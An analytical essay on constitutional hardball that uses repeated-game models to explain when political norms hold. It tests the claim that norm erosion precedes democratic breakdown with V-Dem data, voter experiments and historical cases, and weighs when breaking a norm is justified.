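A norm is self-enforcing when each side keeps it because breaking it would cost more than it gains. The usual model is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Here, cooperating means leaving a legal power unused, and defecting means using it. The game has four payoffs:

- T (temptation) goes to a player who defects while the other cooperates.
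- R (reward) goes to each player if both cooperate.
- P (punishment) goes to each player if both defect.
- S (the sucker's payoff) goes to a player who cooperates while the other defects.

T is the largest, followed by R, P and S. If the players meet only once, each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Both therefore get P, although both would have preferred R.

Repetition can change this. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever. Let δ, the discount factor, be the present value of one unit of payoff in the next round. It lies between 0 and 1, and it is lower if the players are impatient or the game may end soon. Cooperating forever is worth R/(1−δ). Defecting now brings T once and P in every later round, which is worth T + δP/(1−δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

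δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

S does not affect the threshold because the player who defects first never receives it. *Repeated Games* calculates a threshold of 0.5 for T=5, R=3 and P=1.

This works only if the players don't know which round is the last. If they do, they have no reason to cooperate in that round, so they have none in the round before, and so on back to the start. Real people usually cooperate until the last few rounds, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Lame-duck legislators and governors are in those last rounds, which may partly explain what they did in North Carolina and Wisconsin.

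Even when δ is high enough for a norm to survive, its survival is not guaranteed, because permanent defection by both sides is also a stable outcome.

### When parties take turns in office

Usually only one party holds a given power at a time, so the parties don't face the same choice simultaneously. A model in which they alternate in office fits politics better.

Suppose the governing party can break a norm for a one-off gain, g. In each later term, its rival holds office with probability p and, whenever it does, retaliates, causing the first party a loss of c. If δ is the discount factor from one term to the next, the expected loss from retaliation is δpc + δ²pc + δ³pc and so on, which adds up to δpc/(1−δ). Fear of retaliation deters the breach when g is below that amount.

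With g=4, c=3 and δ=0.8, the expected cost is 12p, so the threshold is p=1/3. The table shows how small changes in the assumptions affect the result.

| Assumptions | Expected cost | Does it deter a gain of 4? |
|---|---|---|
| p=0.5 | 6 | Yes |
| p=0.2 | 2.4 | No |
| The breach itself lowers p from 0.5 to 0.3 | 3.6 | No |
| p=0.5, but the rival has weaker means of retaliation, so c=1 | 2 | No |
| p=0.5, but the rival retaliates only once, when it first takes office | 2 | No |
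| p=0.5, but the party cares less about the future, so δ=0.5 | 1.5 | No |

The third row matters most for democracy. A party that redraws districts or takes over an elections board wins extra terms for itself and makes its rival less likely to ever be able to answer. If each term in office is worth 5, lowering p by 0.2 adds another 4 (0.2 × 5 × 4) to the gain. Fear of retaliation is therefore a weak protection against breaches that affect elections, and a better one against those that don't change the rival's chances of winning.

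These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure g and c for a real dispute. The model is still useful for identifying what to find out: how likely the rival is to get the power it would need to retaliate, how soon, what it could lawfully do with that power, and for how long. Only harm that would not have happened anyway should count toward c. If the rival was going to break the norm regardless, its retaliation adds nothing to c and so does not deter a breach.

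### Citizens as enforcers

A government that can keep its rival out of office need not fear its retaliation, so only citizens can punish a breach. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) treats this as a coordination problem. In its model, a ruler needs the support of at least one of two groups of citizens. He can rob one group and share the proceeds with the other. The victims are too weak to stop him alone, and the other group has no immediate reason to help. If both groups would resist an attack on either, he has no reason to try. Both situations are stable, so a country can remain stuck with a ruler who robs one group.

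To reach the good outcome, the groups have to agree beforehand on which acts they will resist, including acts that hurt only the other group. Weingast's main historical case is England's Glorious Revolution. The Tories supported the Crown while it suppressed the Whigs, until James II turned on the Tories as well. The two sides then removed him and set out in the Declaration of Rights what no future king could do.

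*Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast 2014) explains why such agreement is difficult. Ordinary people can punish wrongdoers by refusing to cooperate or by damaging their reputations, but this works only if people agree on what deserves punishment. Some institution has to state that shared view clearly and publicly. Canada's Supreme Court did this in 1981 when it said Pierre Trudeau's plan breached a convention. American courts don't rule on conventions, so voters usually learn whether a norm exists from politicians who have an interest in the answer.

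### What the law lets each side do

Written law affects whether unwritten norms hold, because it limits how each side can retaliate. Helmke and colleagues modeled two parties that can each tilt elections in their own favor up to a legal limit. If restraint collapses, each party will go as far as the law allows, so both compare the present with that outcome. When the limits are similar for both parties, each can hurt the other about equally, and the threat restrains both. When one party has much more room, the other's threat is too weak to deter it, and restraint fails.

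A law that treats the parties the same can still have this unequal effect, but only if the tactics it permits hurt some social groups more than others and those groups vote mostly for one party. Helmke and colleagues argue that both conditions now hold in the United States. Many Democrats live in cities, so they are easier than rural Republicans to pack into a few districts that their party wins by huge margins. Voter ID laws and bans on voting by former felons also fall more heavily on minority and poorer voters, who lean Democratic. The study uses data from the states to trace how the two parties' opportunities and tactics have diverged in recent decades, but it does not claim to rule out other explanations.

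The argument implies that a state gives up a means of retaliating when it hands its district maps to an independent commission, so if only one party's states do this, the other party has less to fear from breaking norms. According to *When Strong Institutions Undermine Strong Democracies* (Helmke and Paine 2022), House Democrats passed a bill in 2019 and again in 2021 to require commissions in every state, but it failed in the Senate. In *Institutions and Political Restraint*, Invernizzi and Ting (2023) use a different model to reach a related result, that parties can sometimes cooperate more easily in systems with fewer checks and balances, provided their norms are strict enough.

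Events since 2025 support the theory only in part. The University of Rochester's *Why don’t all politicians resort to antidemocratic tactics to stay in power?*, an account of the research, describes Democrats as "largely powerless to retaliate" against gerrymandering. But after Texas redrew its map in 2025, California's voters set aside their commission's map and approved one that favored Democrats. The threat of retaliation was real, though it didn't deter Texas. The parties' legal bounds then moved further apart. The National Civic League's *Mid-Cycle Redistricting and Polarization Deliver a “Double Whammy” to Voters* explains that in *Louisiana v. Callais*, the Supreme Court voted six to three to strike down a map with two majority-Black districts and narrowed the use of race in drawing districts. Southern legislatures will probably find it easier to break up districts that elect Democrats.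 Democrats still won the House in November 2026, so the tilt has not made p very small.

### How disagreement starts a spiral

The models above assume that everyone knows when somebody has broken a norm. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod held computer tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The winning strategy, tit for tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. If two tit-for-tat players meet and one defects by mistake, they take turns punishing each other for a long time. However rare such mistakes are, in a long enough game the players' average payoff falls to that of players who choose at random, (T+R+P+S)/4. With S=0 and the other payoffs as before, that is 2.25 instead of 3.

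Disagreement about an unwritten norm has the same effect, except that neither side thinks it made a mistake. One party does something it considers permissible, and its rival sees a breach and answers it. The first party sees that answer as an unprovoked attack and responds, so both sides can believe they are only retaliating.

Breaches grow in a retaliation spiral, whereas tit for tat would keep them the same size. One likely reason is that a party wants its response to hurt enough to deter another breach. Another is that parties use up the milder options. For example, a Senate that has ended the filibuster for lower-court judges can't threaten to do it again.

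Outside observers also have trouble identifying the first breach. In *Evaluating Constitutional Hardball*, Fishkin and Pozen write that the American parties have played hardball "often in response to each other". But Bernstein, in *Constitutional Hardball Yes, Asymmetric Not So Much*, disputes their view of who was to blame for the government shutdowns. The parties are unlikely to agree on who breached first during a dispute if law professors can't agree years later.

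### What forgiving strategies can do

A partial remedy is to let some defections go unpunished, though forgiving too often invites exploitation and forgiving too rarely leaves the players stuck in cycles of punishment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a formula for the best compromise when mistakes are rare, which is to forgive with a probability equal to the smaller of 1−(T−R)/(R−S) and (R−P)/(T−P). With the payoffs used here, that means forgiving one defection in three, although the encyclopedia gives the figure as 25 percent. Gradual tit for tat instead punishes each new defection for longer than the last, but cooperates twice afterward to offer peace. It beat ordinary tit for tat in some later tournaments, although no strategy is best against every opponent.

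People also become more patient when they know that mistakes happen. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 people play a repeated game in pairs for money, with a 7/8 chance of another round after each one. In the main versions, the computer reversed one choice in eight, and players could not tell whether a partner had meant to defect. Where the payoffs made cooperation sustainable, players still cooperated 63 to 77 percent of the time right after a partner's first defection, compared with 13 to 42 percent in similar games without errors. The successful strategies let the first defection pass, and many also tried to return to cooperation after punishing. But when the benefit of cooperation was too small to sustain it, people who always defected earned the most.

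A later team replicated the experiment, according to FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*. In a companion study by Rand and Fudenberg, players who could see their partners' intentions cooperated about as much as in games without errors.

The computer's errors in the laboratory were random, but a politician can break a norm deliberately and call it a misunderstanding. If a party always waits for a second breach, its rival can breach the norm once without retaliation, and once may be enough to win a seat on the Supreme Court. Waiting makes more sense when the harm is small or reversible and the norm's limits really were unclear. The party can then say what it thinks the rule is and what it will do if the breach happens again, so that its rival can't plausibly claim to have misunderstood.

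### The fight over judges as a test

Judicial confirmations are a good test of the deterrence theory because a Senate majority has the same legal powers whichever party holds it. Under that theory, this symmetry should have encouraged restraint, and for decades it may have. Salon's *Tilting the playing field* (2018) cites an analysis in which an average of fewer than one judicial nominee a year faced a motion to end debate in the 40 years before Barack Obama took office. From 2009 to 2013 the average was more than seven, a large increase even though such motions are an imperfect measure of filibusters.

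Democrats then ended the filibuster for lower-court nominees in 2013. Mitch McConnell warned them that they would regret it, and in 2017 his party ended it for Supreme Court nominees. The theory predicts this reply but has more difficulty explaining why the warning failed. Judges serve for life, so g was high. Democrats also had reason to think that Republicans would abolish the filibuster when it suited them, since Bill Frist had threatened to in 2005. In the model in *The Weight of Precedent* (Goldstein and Schumock 2024), a party that expects its rival to break a norm has more reason to break it first and take the gain.

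Helmke and Paine explain the decline of restraint over judges differently. Every state has two senators, which favors small, rural states and therefore Republicans, so hardball is safer for them. This explanation fits the refusal to consider Merrick Garland in 2016 better than it fits 2013, when Democrats, the disadvantaged party, moved first. Democrats have also just won 56 Senate seats despite this bias.

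The Garland case also shows how long retaliation can take. To retaliate in kind, Democrats need a Senate majority while a Republican is president. In January 2027, six Congresses after the 2016 breach, they will have that for the first time since. If a party discounts future harm by a fifth for each Congress, a retaliation worth 3 counts for about 0.8 after six, so Republicans could reasonably have ignored it in 2016. But Senate Democrats are now threatening to keep seats empty, so it would have been premature to conclude a few years after the breach that it had gone unanswered.

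Some breaches have gone unanswered. After the rushed confirmation of Amy Coney Barrett in 2020, many Democrats wanted to enlarge the Supreme Court, and their party held the presidency and both houses of Congress from 2021 to 2023. Doing so would have required first ending the filibuster for legislation, and two Democratic senators refused even to weaken it. The model treats a party as one player, but in a closely divided Senate, a party's threat to retaliate is credible only if its least willing members would carry it out.

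The theory therefore predicted the direction of events reasonably well, but their timing and size poorly. Forecasters can also easily choose values of g and c afterwards that fit whatever happened, so a forecast is worth more if they write down their estimates first.

### Belief and short horizons

Some restraint has little to do with fear of retaliation. In 1937 the Republicans were so weak that they could not have answered Franklin Roosevelt's court-packing plan for years. With retaliation so unlikely, the model predicts that Democrats would pass the plan, but Democratic senators stopped it. They gave constitutional reasons, though some also feared giving Roosevelt more power over his own party.

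Research on ordinary people makes such principles plausible. Hadfield and Weingast review evidence that people obey rules more readily when they think the rules treat them fairly, and that they will punish bad behavior even when doing so leaves them worse off. Fudenberg and his colleagues found that such motives did little to explain who cooperated when self-interest already strongly favored cooperation. Sincere belief may therefore matter most when a breach would be safe and advantageous. It can also make retaliation more likely, because people who believe in a norm are angrier when someone breaks it. Evidence that officials felt bound, the second part of the Jennings test, can therefore help predict behavior as well as show that a norm exists.

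Leaders also tend to look less far ahead than their parties do. In the table, a party with δ=0.8 would keep the norm at p=0.5, but a leader with δ=0.5 would break it. Goldstein and Schumock argue that a party can restrain its leader by threatening to withhold money, support at a convention or help with his program. The threat works only if the party would accept the short-term damage to itself.

The main example is the tradition that presidents serve no more than two terms, which lasted 144 years without any law requiring it. Republicans refused to nominate Ulysses Grant for a third term in 1880 and Theodore Roosevelt in 1912. Democrats nominated Franklin Roosevelt for a third term in 1940, and he won. The Twenty-second Amendment made the limit law in 1951.

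The Twenty-second Amendment bars Trump from winning another presidential election, so he has less reason than most politicians to worry about how Democrats will use a power later. In 2026 he pressed Republican senators to get around the filibuster to pass his voting bill. The senators, many of whom expected to stay in the Senate after he left office, kept the filibuster.

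## Does the erosion of norms come before democratic breakdown?

A spiral of retaliation over judges or district maps does far more harm if it ends democracy. Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt argue in *How Democracies Die* that politicians who abandon forbearance and mutual toleration have often caused their democracies to break down. People who call an act of hardball dangerous usually have this argument in mind.

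Stated precisely, the claim is that a democracy whose politicians increasingly break unwritten norms is more likely to break down within some fixed period, say ten years, than a similar democracy whose politicians keep them. Breakdown means the end of democratic rule, and backsliding may stop well short of it. People who make the claim can mean any of these:

- Norm erosion is a cause. Breaches make breakdown more likely, for example by teaching each side to fear the other's victory, so restoring the norms would lower the risk.
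- Norm erosion is an early warning. Breaches tend to come first, for whatever reason, so an observer who sees them should raise their estimate of the risk.
- Norm erosion is a symptom. Polarization, or the conflict behind it, produces both the breaches and the breakdown, so better behavior by politicians would leave the danger where it was.

If the erosion of norms is a symptom of deeper conflict, it can still be a useful warning if it is easier to see than the conflict itself. But politicians have a reason to hold back for democracy's sake only if eroding norms helps cause democratic breakdown.

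### The historical cases

Chile is one of Levitsky and Ziblatt's main examples. Its parties had compromised for decades before the Cold War divided them. In 1970 the socialist Salvador Allende won the presidency with about 36 percent of the vote. He had no majority in Congress, so he used decrees and legal loopholes to take over private companies. His opponents in Congress used impeachment to remove his ministers. In August 1973 the lower house declared that the government was breaking the constitution. The armed forces seized power less than a month later.

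In Spain in the 1930s, neither the left nor the right accepted that the other could legitimately govern. Part of the left revolted in 1934 when a conservative Catholic party entered the cabinet, and part of the army rebelled in 1936 after the left won an election. In the United States before the Civil War, toleration between the parties collapsed over slavery. In 1856 a Southern congressman beat the antislavery senator Charles Sumner unconscious in the Senate chamber.

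All these stories end badly because the book is about democracies that failed. The political scientist Barbara Geddes warned in 1990 that researchers who look only at cases with the outcome they want to explain can't tell its causes from things that are common everywhere. Politicians broke, or arguably broke, important conventions in Australia in 1975, Canada in 2008 and Britain in 2019, but all three countries are still democracies. A democracy can also end without any erosion of norms. The largest one-year fall recorded by V-Dem, a research project that scores every country's level of democracy, was in the Netherlands in 1940, when Germany invaded.

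Levitsky and Ziblatt could reply that they wanted to explain how democracies die, not estimate how many do. They also discuss democracies that survived, such as Belgium and Finland in the 1930s, though mainly to show how established parties kept extremists out of power. A close study of one country can show how one breach of a norm led to the next, and in Chile each side's lawful moves plainly gave the other a reason to go further. But very high inflation, strikes and covert American support for Allende's opponents also came before the coup, and one case isn't enough to separate their effects from those of eroding norms. In the American case, the erosion of norms looks more like a symptom of the conflict over slavery. The parties had kept the peace largely by keeping slavery off the agenda, and more courtesy in Congress would not have settled whether slavery should continue.

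### A base-rate example

Some invented numbers illustrate how much it matters to leave out the democracies that survived. Suppose that 10 of 100 democracies break down within a decade, 9 of them after norms eroded, and that norms also eroded in 45 of the 90 that survived.

| Hypothetical democracies | Broke down | Survived | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norms eroded | 9 | 45 | 54 |
| Norms held | 1 | 45 | 46 |
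| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Of the 54 democracies where norms eroded, 9 broke down (about 17 percent) and 45 survived. That risk is well above the overall 10 percent and almost eight times the 2 percent where norms held, so erosion is a real warning sign here. But someone who studied only the breakdowns could greatly overestimate the danger, because erosion came before 90 percent of them.

The same result follows from Bayes' rule. Without information about norms, the odds of breakdown are 10 to 90, or 1 to 9. Erosion is 1.8 times as common among the breakdowns (90 percent) as among the survivors (50 percent), so the odds become 1.8 to 9, or 1 to 5, which is a probability of one in six. If norms had eroded in only 9 of the 90 survivors, erosion would imply a 50 percent risk of breakdown. How strongly erosion predicts breakdown therefore depends heavily on how common it is among democracies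 that survive, which studies of failed democracies can't measure.

The closest real figure is for a later stage, after a country's democracy score has already fallen substantially. V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) calls such countries "autocratizing" and lists 44 of them. Of these, 28 were democracies when the decline began, and 15 of the 28 (54 percent) have since broken down. This share could overstate the danger because the list leaves out countries that have started to recover. V-Dem lists those separately, and nine of them also began as democracies, of which four broke down before starting to recover. Including these nine gives 19 out of 37, or about half. The true figure could be higher, because V-Dem identified eight of the surviving democracies as autocratizing only in the last two years, and their declines may continue.

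An observer who waits for a measured decline therefore gets a much more reliable warning than in the invented example, but has less time to act on it.

### What the American numbers show

On V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1 and covers both elections and limits on executive power, the United States fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025. It now ranks 51st of 179 countries. The drop was about three times as large as any other country's that year and the largest in American history. Only 36 of the 25,464 yearly scores since 1789 followed a larger one-year drop. V-Dem's uncertainty range for 2025 is 0.51 to 0.62, and even its top is far below the 2024 estimate.

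The narrower Electoral Democracy Index fell less, from 0.84 to 0.74. V-Dem rescores the quality of elections only in election years, so those scores for 2025 are still based on the 2024 election. The largest declines were in oversight of the executive, the rule of law and freedom of expression.

V-Dem gets most of its data from experts on each country, usually five or more for each question. Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) draws on hundreds of American political scientists, who rate their own country from 0 to 100. Their average fell from 67 in November 2024 to 53 in April 2025, then rose to 60 in July 2026. They recently gave Mexico 60, Poland 63 and Canada 88. In July, 55 percent of them thought the United States had fair elections and moderate checks on power, while 41 percent thought it had unfair elections and weak checks. Bright Line Watch (2026) surveyed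 492 experts in October, shortly before the midterms, and still described the change since the low point as a partial rebound.

Other organizations recorded a much smaller fall. Pew Research Center has collected the scores for the United States from V-Dem, Freedom House (an advocacy group) and the Economist Intelligence Unit (a research company).

| Year | V-Dem, liberal democracy (0–1) | Freedom House (0–100) | EIU (0–10) |
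|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 0.85 | 94 | 8.18 |
| 2016 | 0.83 | 89 | 7.98 |
| 2020 | 0.73 | 83 | 7.92 |
| 2023 | 0.79 | 83 | 7.85 |
| 2024 | 0.75 | 84 | 7.85 |
| 2025 | 0.57 | 81 | 7.65 |

Converted to a scale from 0 to 100, the scores fell between 2024 and 2025 by 18 points for V-Dem, 3 for Freedom House and 2 for the EIU. The indices measure somewhat different things, so these numbers aren't strictly comparable, but how severe the decline looks depends on which index is quoted. Freedom House now also publishes a quarterly assessment, the *US Democracy Tracker* (2026), which rated one area of American democracy stable from July to October 2026, five under pressure and two of serious concern.

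### Can expert ratings be trusted?

Gloomy news could lead experts to lower their democracy scores even if nothing had changed. Little and Meng, in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, therefore looked at indicators that require less judgment, such as how well incumbents perform in elections. They found little evidence that democracy had declined worldwide over the previous decade. Their results may differ from the experts' scores, they suggested, because the experts are biased or because leaders are switching to subtler methods that objective indicators miss.

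V-Dem's researchers tested their data for growing pessimism among the experts and found none. They also objected that supposedly objective indicators contain hidden judgments, such as what counts as an election. In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues tried to combine the approaches by using easily observed facts to predict the experts' scores. They found some decline, but it started later and was smaller than some of the original indexes suggest. Little and Meng later replied in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* that they had wanted to provoke a debate about measurement, not to settle how global democracy had changed.

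Their challenge weakens the claim that democracy is collapsing everywhere. It is less effective against the American figures, because a stable world average is compatible with a steep fall in one country, and their data end before 2025. Objective indicators are also badly suited to measuring constitutional hardball. Trump's dismissal of the inspectors general, for example, would not have affected a count of elections and changes of government.

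There are still reasons to discount the experts a little. Bright Line Watch compared their earlier forecasts of 69 harmful events, such as deadly violence over an election result, with what happened and found them too pessimistic. In July 2026, the experts expected American democracy's rating to reach 72 by 2032 if a Democrat wins the presidency in 2028, and to fall to 49 if a Republican endorsed by Trump wins. They may be right, but people who simply preferred Democrats would give similar answers.

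Another problem with using expert scores to test Levitsky and Ziblatt's claim is that the scores can include norm erosion, so a fall in them can't show that the erosion came first. V-Dem, for example, asks whether the legislature investigates wrongdoing by the executive in practice. A Congress that stops doing so breaks a norm and lowers the country's score at the same time.

### How voters respond

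If broken norms cause democratic breakdown, voters have to let it happen. In *Democracy in America?* (2020), Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik tested whether voters would. They asked almost 1,700 Americans to choose between pairs of imaginary candidates, some of whom held undemocratic positions, such as closing polling stations in areas that support the other party or ignoring rulings by judges the other party had appointed. Such a position reduced a candidate's vote share by 11.7 percent on average. In pairings that resembled real elections, with a typical Democrat against a typical Republican, the reduction was only 3.5 percent.

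A penalty of that size changes the result only in close races, and a party that draws its own districts can keep those rare. Real candidates can explain themselves to voters, unlike the hypothetical ones in the experiment, so the actual penalty might be smaller. But it was similar in the 2022 midterms, when Republicans who denied the outcome of the 2020 election did about two or three percentage points worse in statewide races than other Republicans. Svolik and three colleagues later ran similar experiments in seven European countries and found that voters on the right, particularly the radical right, were the most tolerant of undemocratic candidates.

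Leaders may also change what their supporters believe. In *Elite Rhetoric Can Undermine Democratic Norms* (2021), Katherine Clayton and colleagues showed some participants a series of Trump's statements attacking the legitimacy of the 2020 election. Those who approved of Trump lost confidence in elections and became more likely to think the vote was rigged. Their support for democracy in general and for political violence did not measurably change. In an experiment by Nicolas Berlinski and colleagues, claims of fraud in the 2018 midterms also reduced confidence in elections but not support for democracy.

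Recent opinion polls fit this pattern only partly. According to Bright Line Watch, the share of Republicans who think American elections are free of pervasive fraud fell from 50 percent in February 2025 to 25 percent in July 2026, while Trump kept making unsupported claims of fraud. But Republicans' confidence in the vote count did not measurably change around his national address on July 16. And although Republican leaders have redrawn maps and prosecuted opponents, their voters have become less approving of these tactics. Republican approval of mid-decade redistricting fell from 52 to 34 percent in ten months, and fewer Republicans than in 2019 think it appropriate to use the Justice Department to investigate political opponents.

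People's support for democratic norms seems to depend more on what they believe about the other side than on how much they dislike it. Alia Braley and colleagues (2023), in *Why Voters Who Value Democracy Participate in Democratic Backsliding*, found that Americans overestimate how willing their opponents are to undermine democracy. People who were given accurate information became less willing to break democratic norms themselves. A much larger study by Jan Voelkel and colleagues (2024) tested 25 ways of improving political attitudes on more than 32,000 participants, and correcting such misperceptions was among the most effective at reducing support for undemocratic practices. By contrast, David Broockman, Joshua Kalla and Sean Westwood (2023) changed how warmly people felt toward the other party and found little effect on their support for democratic norms.

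These results favor the causal version somewhat. A visible breach gives the other side evidence that its opponents can't be trusted, and people who believe that are more willing to break norms themselves. The results also count against the simplest form of the symptom version, in which partisan hatred drives everything. But polarization still matters, because Graham and Svolik found that strong partisans punished their own side least. These experiments all measured attitudes or votes, and none could measure whether a democracy survived.

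### Democracies that recovered

Hungary declined the most of the 24 countries where V-Dem found autocratization after a period of relative stability. Its liberal democracy score fell by 0.45 after 2009, and since 2018 V-Dem has classified it as an electoral autocracy, a country that holds elections without meeting the minimum standards of democracy. Yet Viktor Orbán lost the election on April 12, 2026. The Tisza party of Péter Magyar, a former member of Orbán's party, won 141 of the 199 seats, and Orbán's alliance fell from 135 to 52. Turnout was 79 percent, the highest since the end of communism.

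Orbán had rewritten the electoral system to favor the largest party, which in 2026 was Tisza. With 53 percent of the party-list vote, Tisza won 71 percent of the seats, enough to change the constitution. According to *Breaking the Spell* (2026), a summary by the campaign group D-Hub, the new government has moved quickly to undo Orbán's hold on the state, "not always without controversy".

The result shows that voters can reverse breakdown as V-Dem defines it. It doesn't show that the erosion was harmless, since Orbán governed for sixteen years under rules he had tilted in his favor.

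Poland and Brazil began to recover before their democracies broke down. Poland's governing party lost the 2023 election, and Brazil's lost in 2022. Their V-Dem scores have since risen by 0.23 and 0.16 respectively, though Poland's is still below its 2015 level. Mauritius became an autocracy in 2023, but voters replaced the government in 2024 and the country was a democracy again by 2025. Zambia also recovered after an election in 2021, but its new government then began to restrict the press, and V-Dem now classifies the country as an autocracy again.

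Most of these recoveries began when a government lost an election and left office. Breaches that make such a defeat less likely, such as taking over an elections board or keeping the main challenger off the ballot, are therefore more dangerous than equally flagrant breaches that don't interfere with elections.

Voters in the United States have so far kept the power to remove their leaders through elections. In *U.S. Democratic Backsliding in Comparative Perspective*, Carrier and Carothers (2025) compared Trump's first seven months back in office with backsliding in seven other countries, including Hungary, Poland and Turkey. They thought he had moved faster than most of the other leaders but had done less severe damage, partly because he had not yet changed institutions as deeply. Staffan Lindberg of V-Dem called the midterms a "critical test" of American elections before they were held.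 The president's party then lost both houses of Congress. That result is good evidence that voters still have this power, but a president's party usually loses seats at midterms, and V-Dem has not yet published its scores for 2026.

### Which version the evidence supports

The evidence best supports the view that norm erosion is an early warning of democratic breakdown, provided this means a moderate increase in risk. In Chile and Spain, politicians broke norms before democracy collapsed, and V-Dem's figures suggest that about half of democracies in measurable decline eventually break down. But too little is known about the democracies that survived norm-breaking to give a precise probability for a country where it has only begun.

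The claim that breaking norms helps cause democratic breakdown is plausible. Experiments support some of the steps between the two, though the effects are small, and there is no good estimate of how much a single breach raises the risk. The claim that broken norms are only a symptom of polarization fits the American Civil War well. It is weaker as a general explanation because it implies that breaches add no risk once a country is polarized, and research on what people believe about their opponents suggests that they add some.

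Better data could distinguish between these versions. Researchers would need a dated list of norm breaches in every democracy, including stable ones, compiled by people who don't know what happened next. They would have to keep the list separate from the democracy scores they want to predict, and measure polarization before each breach. They could start with lists of political events, but Democratic Erosion (2025), an academic consortium, warns that such data are hard to combine into scores that are comparable across countries. If breaches still predicted breakdown among equally polarized countries, the simple symptom version would be wrong.

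Proving that the erosion of norms causes democratic breakdown would require chances to break norms that arise almost at random. Judges die at unpredictable times, so some legislatures get a chance to block or rush an appointment while otherwise similar ones don't. The fifty American states have had many such vacancies, and researchers could compare how their politicians behaved afterward. But state governments break norms far more often than they stop being democratic, so even this comparison would measure backsliding better than breakdown.

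## When breaking a norm is justified, and who gets to say

If breaking norms makes democratic breakdown more likely, politicians need a good reason to break them. Sometimes they have one. A norm can keep the peace among people in power by shutting everyone else out, and ending such a norm may be worth a period of conflict.

### Norms that deserved to go

In 1909 Britain's House of Lords, most of whose members had inherited their seats, could legally reject any bill, but by convention it left taxation to the elected House of Commons. That April the Liberal chancellor, David Lloyd George, proposed new taxes on land and high incomes to pay for welfare programs. The Conservative majority in the Lords rejected his budget on November 30 by 350 votes to 75. In their defense, the peers said they would pass the budget if the Liberals won an election on it, according to the Journal of Liberal History's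 *The House of Lords vetoes Lloyd George’s People’s Budget*. The prime minister, H. H. Asquith, replied that they had set aside "the unwritten but time-honoured conventions of our Constitution", as quoted in the Journal of Liberal History's *The Liberal government clears the decks for the first election of 1910*.

The Liberals lost 123 seats in the January 1910 election but stayed in office with Irish and Labour support, and the Lords let the budget through. Asquith then set out to end the Lords' veto over legislation. To do this, he needed the king to threaten to create enough Liberal peers to outvote the Conservatives. Barnett notes that Edward VII had refused to create any until voters approved the budget. His successor, George V, agreed to create them if the Liberals won again, which they did in December 1910. The Lords gave way in August 1911. Under the Parliament Act, they could no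 longer stop money bills and could delay most others for only about two years.

Both sides had played hardball, but Asquith's threat to pack the House of Lords is easier to defend. The Lords' position would have let an unelected house force an election over any budget it disliked, and only Liberal governments had to fear this, because Conservatives always controlled the Lords. Asquith's threat moved power from hereditary peers to elected MPs, and he fought two elections before the Lords had to decide.

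The American case is harder because the norm at fault was a form of restraint. The toleration between the parties depended on excluding Black citizens. The House passed antilynching bills in 1922, 1937 and 1940, and Southern senators blocked all three. Ending that arrangement was right, even though it helped make the parties more hostile to each other. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Daniel Ziblatt accepts that democratization often means demolishing "norms of hierarchy". But he thinks mutual toleration and forbearance are worth keeping whatever their origin, because they protect whoever loses an election.

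The law professor Jedediah Purdy is less willing to defend norms in general. In *Normcore*, published in *Dissent*, he argues that norms are conservative by nature because they create stability by preserving existing habits, including the habit of leaving certain policies unquestioned. He compares them to statues of dead leaders, because people need to know what a statue stands for before they can tell whether to keep it. In *Democracy is Norm Erosion*, Robin (2018) warns the left that people would use the same appeals to norms against Bernie Sanders if he won the presidency with a radical Congress.

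Purdy does think a few norms are essential, the ones that let elections settle conflicts. He therefore treats politicians' lies about election results as a much more serious breach than ending the filibuster. That ranking seems right, but his wider standard, egalitarian democracy, won't settle many disputes. Trump's supporters, for example, also say they are taking power back from an unelected elite. A useful test has to work for people who disagree about which side represents democracy.

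### Has American hardball been one-sided?

Politicians often defend breaking a norm by pointing to the other party's record. In *Asymmetric Constitutional Hardball*, Fishkin and Pozen argue that Republicans have played hardball more often and more intensely than Democrats since the mid-1990s. Their Republican examples include Bill Clinton's impeachment, 1,052 subpoenas issued by one House committee chairman, the firing of the Senate parliamentarian in 2001, threats to default on the national debt, and the refusal to consider Merrick Garland's Supreme Court nomination. Their shorter list of Democratic examples includes filibusters of George W. Bush's judicial nominees, token Senate sessions that kept him from making recess appointments, and Barack Obama's deferral of deportations.

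Fishkin and Pozen admit that nobody can count hardball objectively and that their own politics may affect what they notice, so they also compare the kinds of tactics each party has used. Both parties had used the tactics they list for Democrats, but by 2018 Democrats had not credibly threatened a default, passed laws likely to reduce Republican turnout, or impeached a president.

Their explanation starts with uneven polarization. Republicans had moved further right than Democrats had moved left. In a 2010 poll, most Republicans preferred politicians who stand firm, while most Democrats preferred those who compromise. Republican officeholders also answered to a more unified movement. A government shutdown does less damage to the goals of a party that wants the government to do less. And many Republicans believed they were restoring a lost constitution, so breaking recent customs looked to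 them like a duty.

In *Constitutional Hardball Yes, Asymmetric Not So Much*, David Bernstein accepts that Republicans have increasingly played hardball, but he doubts that Democrats have played less. He argues that if Congress was to blame for the shutdowns under Clinton, then Democrats in Congress caused nine under Ronald Reagan and George H. W. Bush. He adds Obama-era examples that Fishkin and Pozen left out, such as the Justice Department's refusal to defend a federal law against same-sex marriage and the nuclear deal with Iran. He points out that the analysts they cite as agreeing with them are all on the left.

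Bernstein's best argument is that Republicans had more opportunity to play hardball. Congressional leaders have most reason to do so against a president of the other party. In the period studied, Republicans controlled at least one house under a Democratic president for twelve years, while Democrats did so under a Republican president for only three and a half. Even if both parties behaved identically, the Republican list would be more than three times as long.

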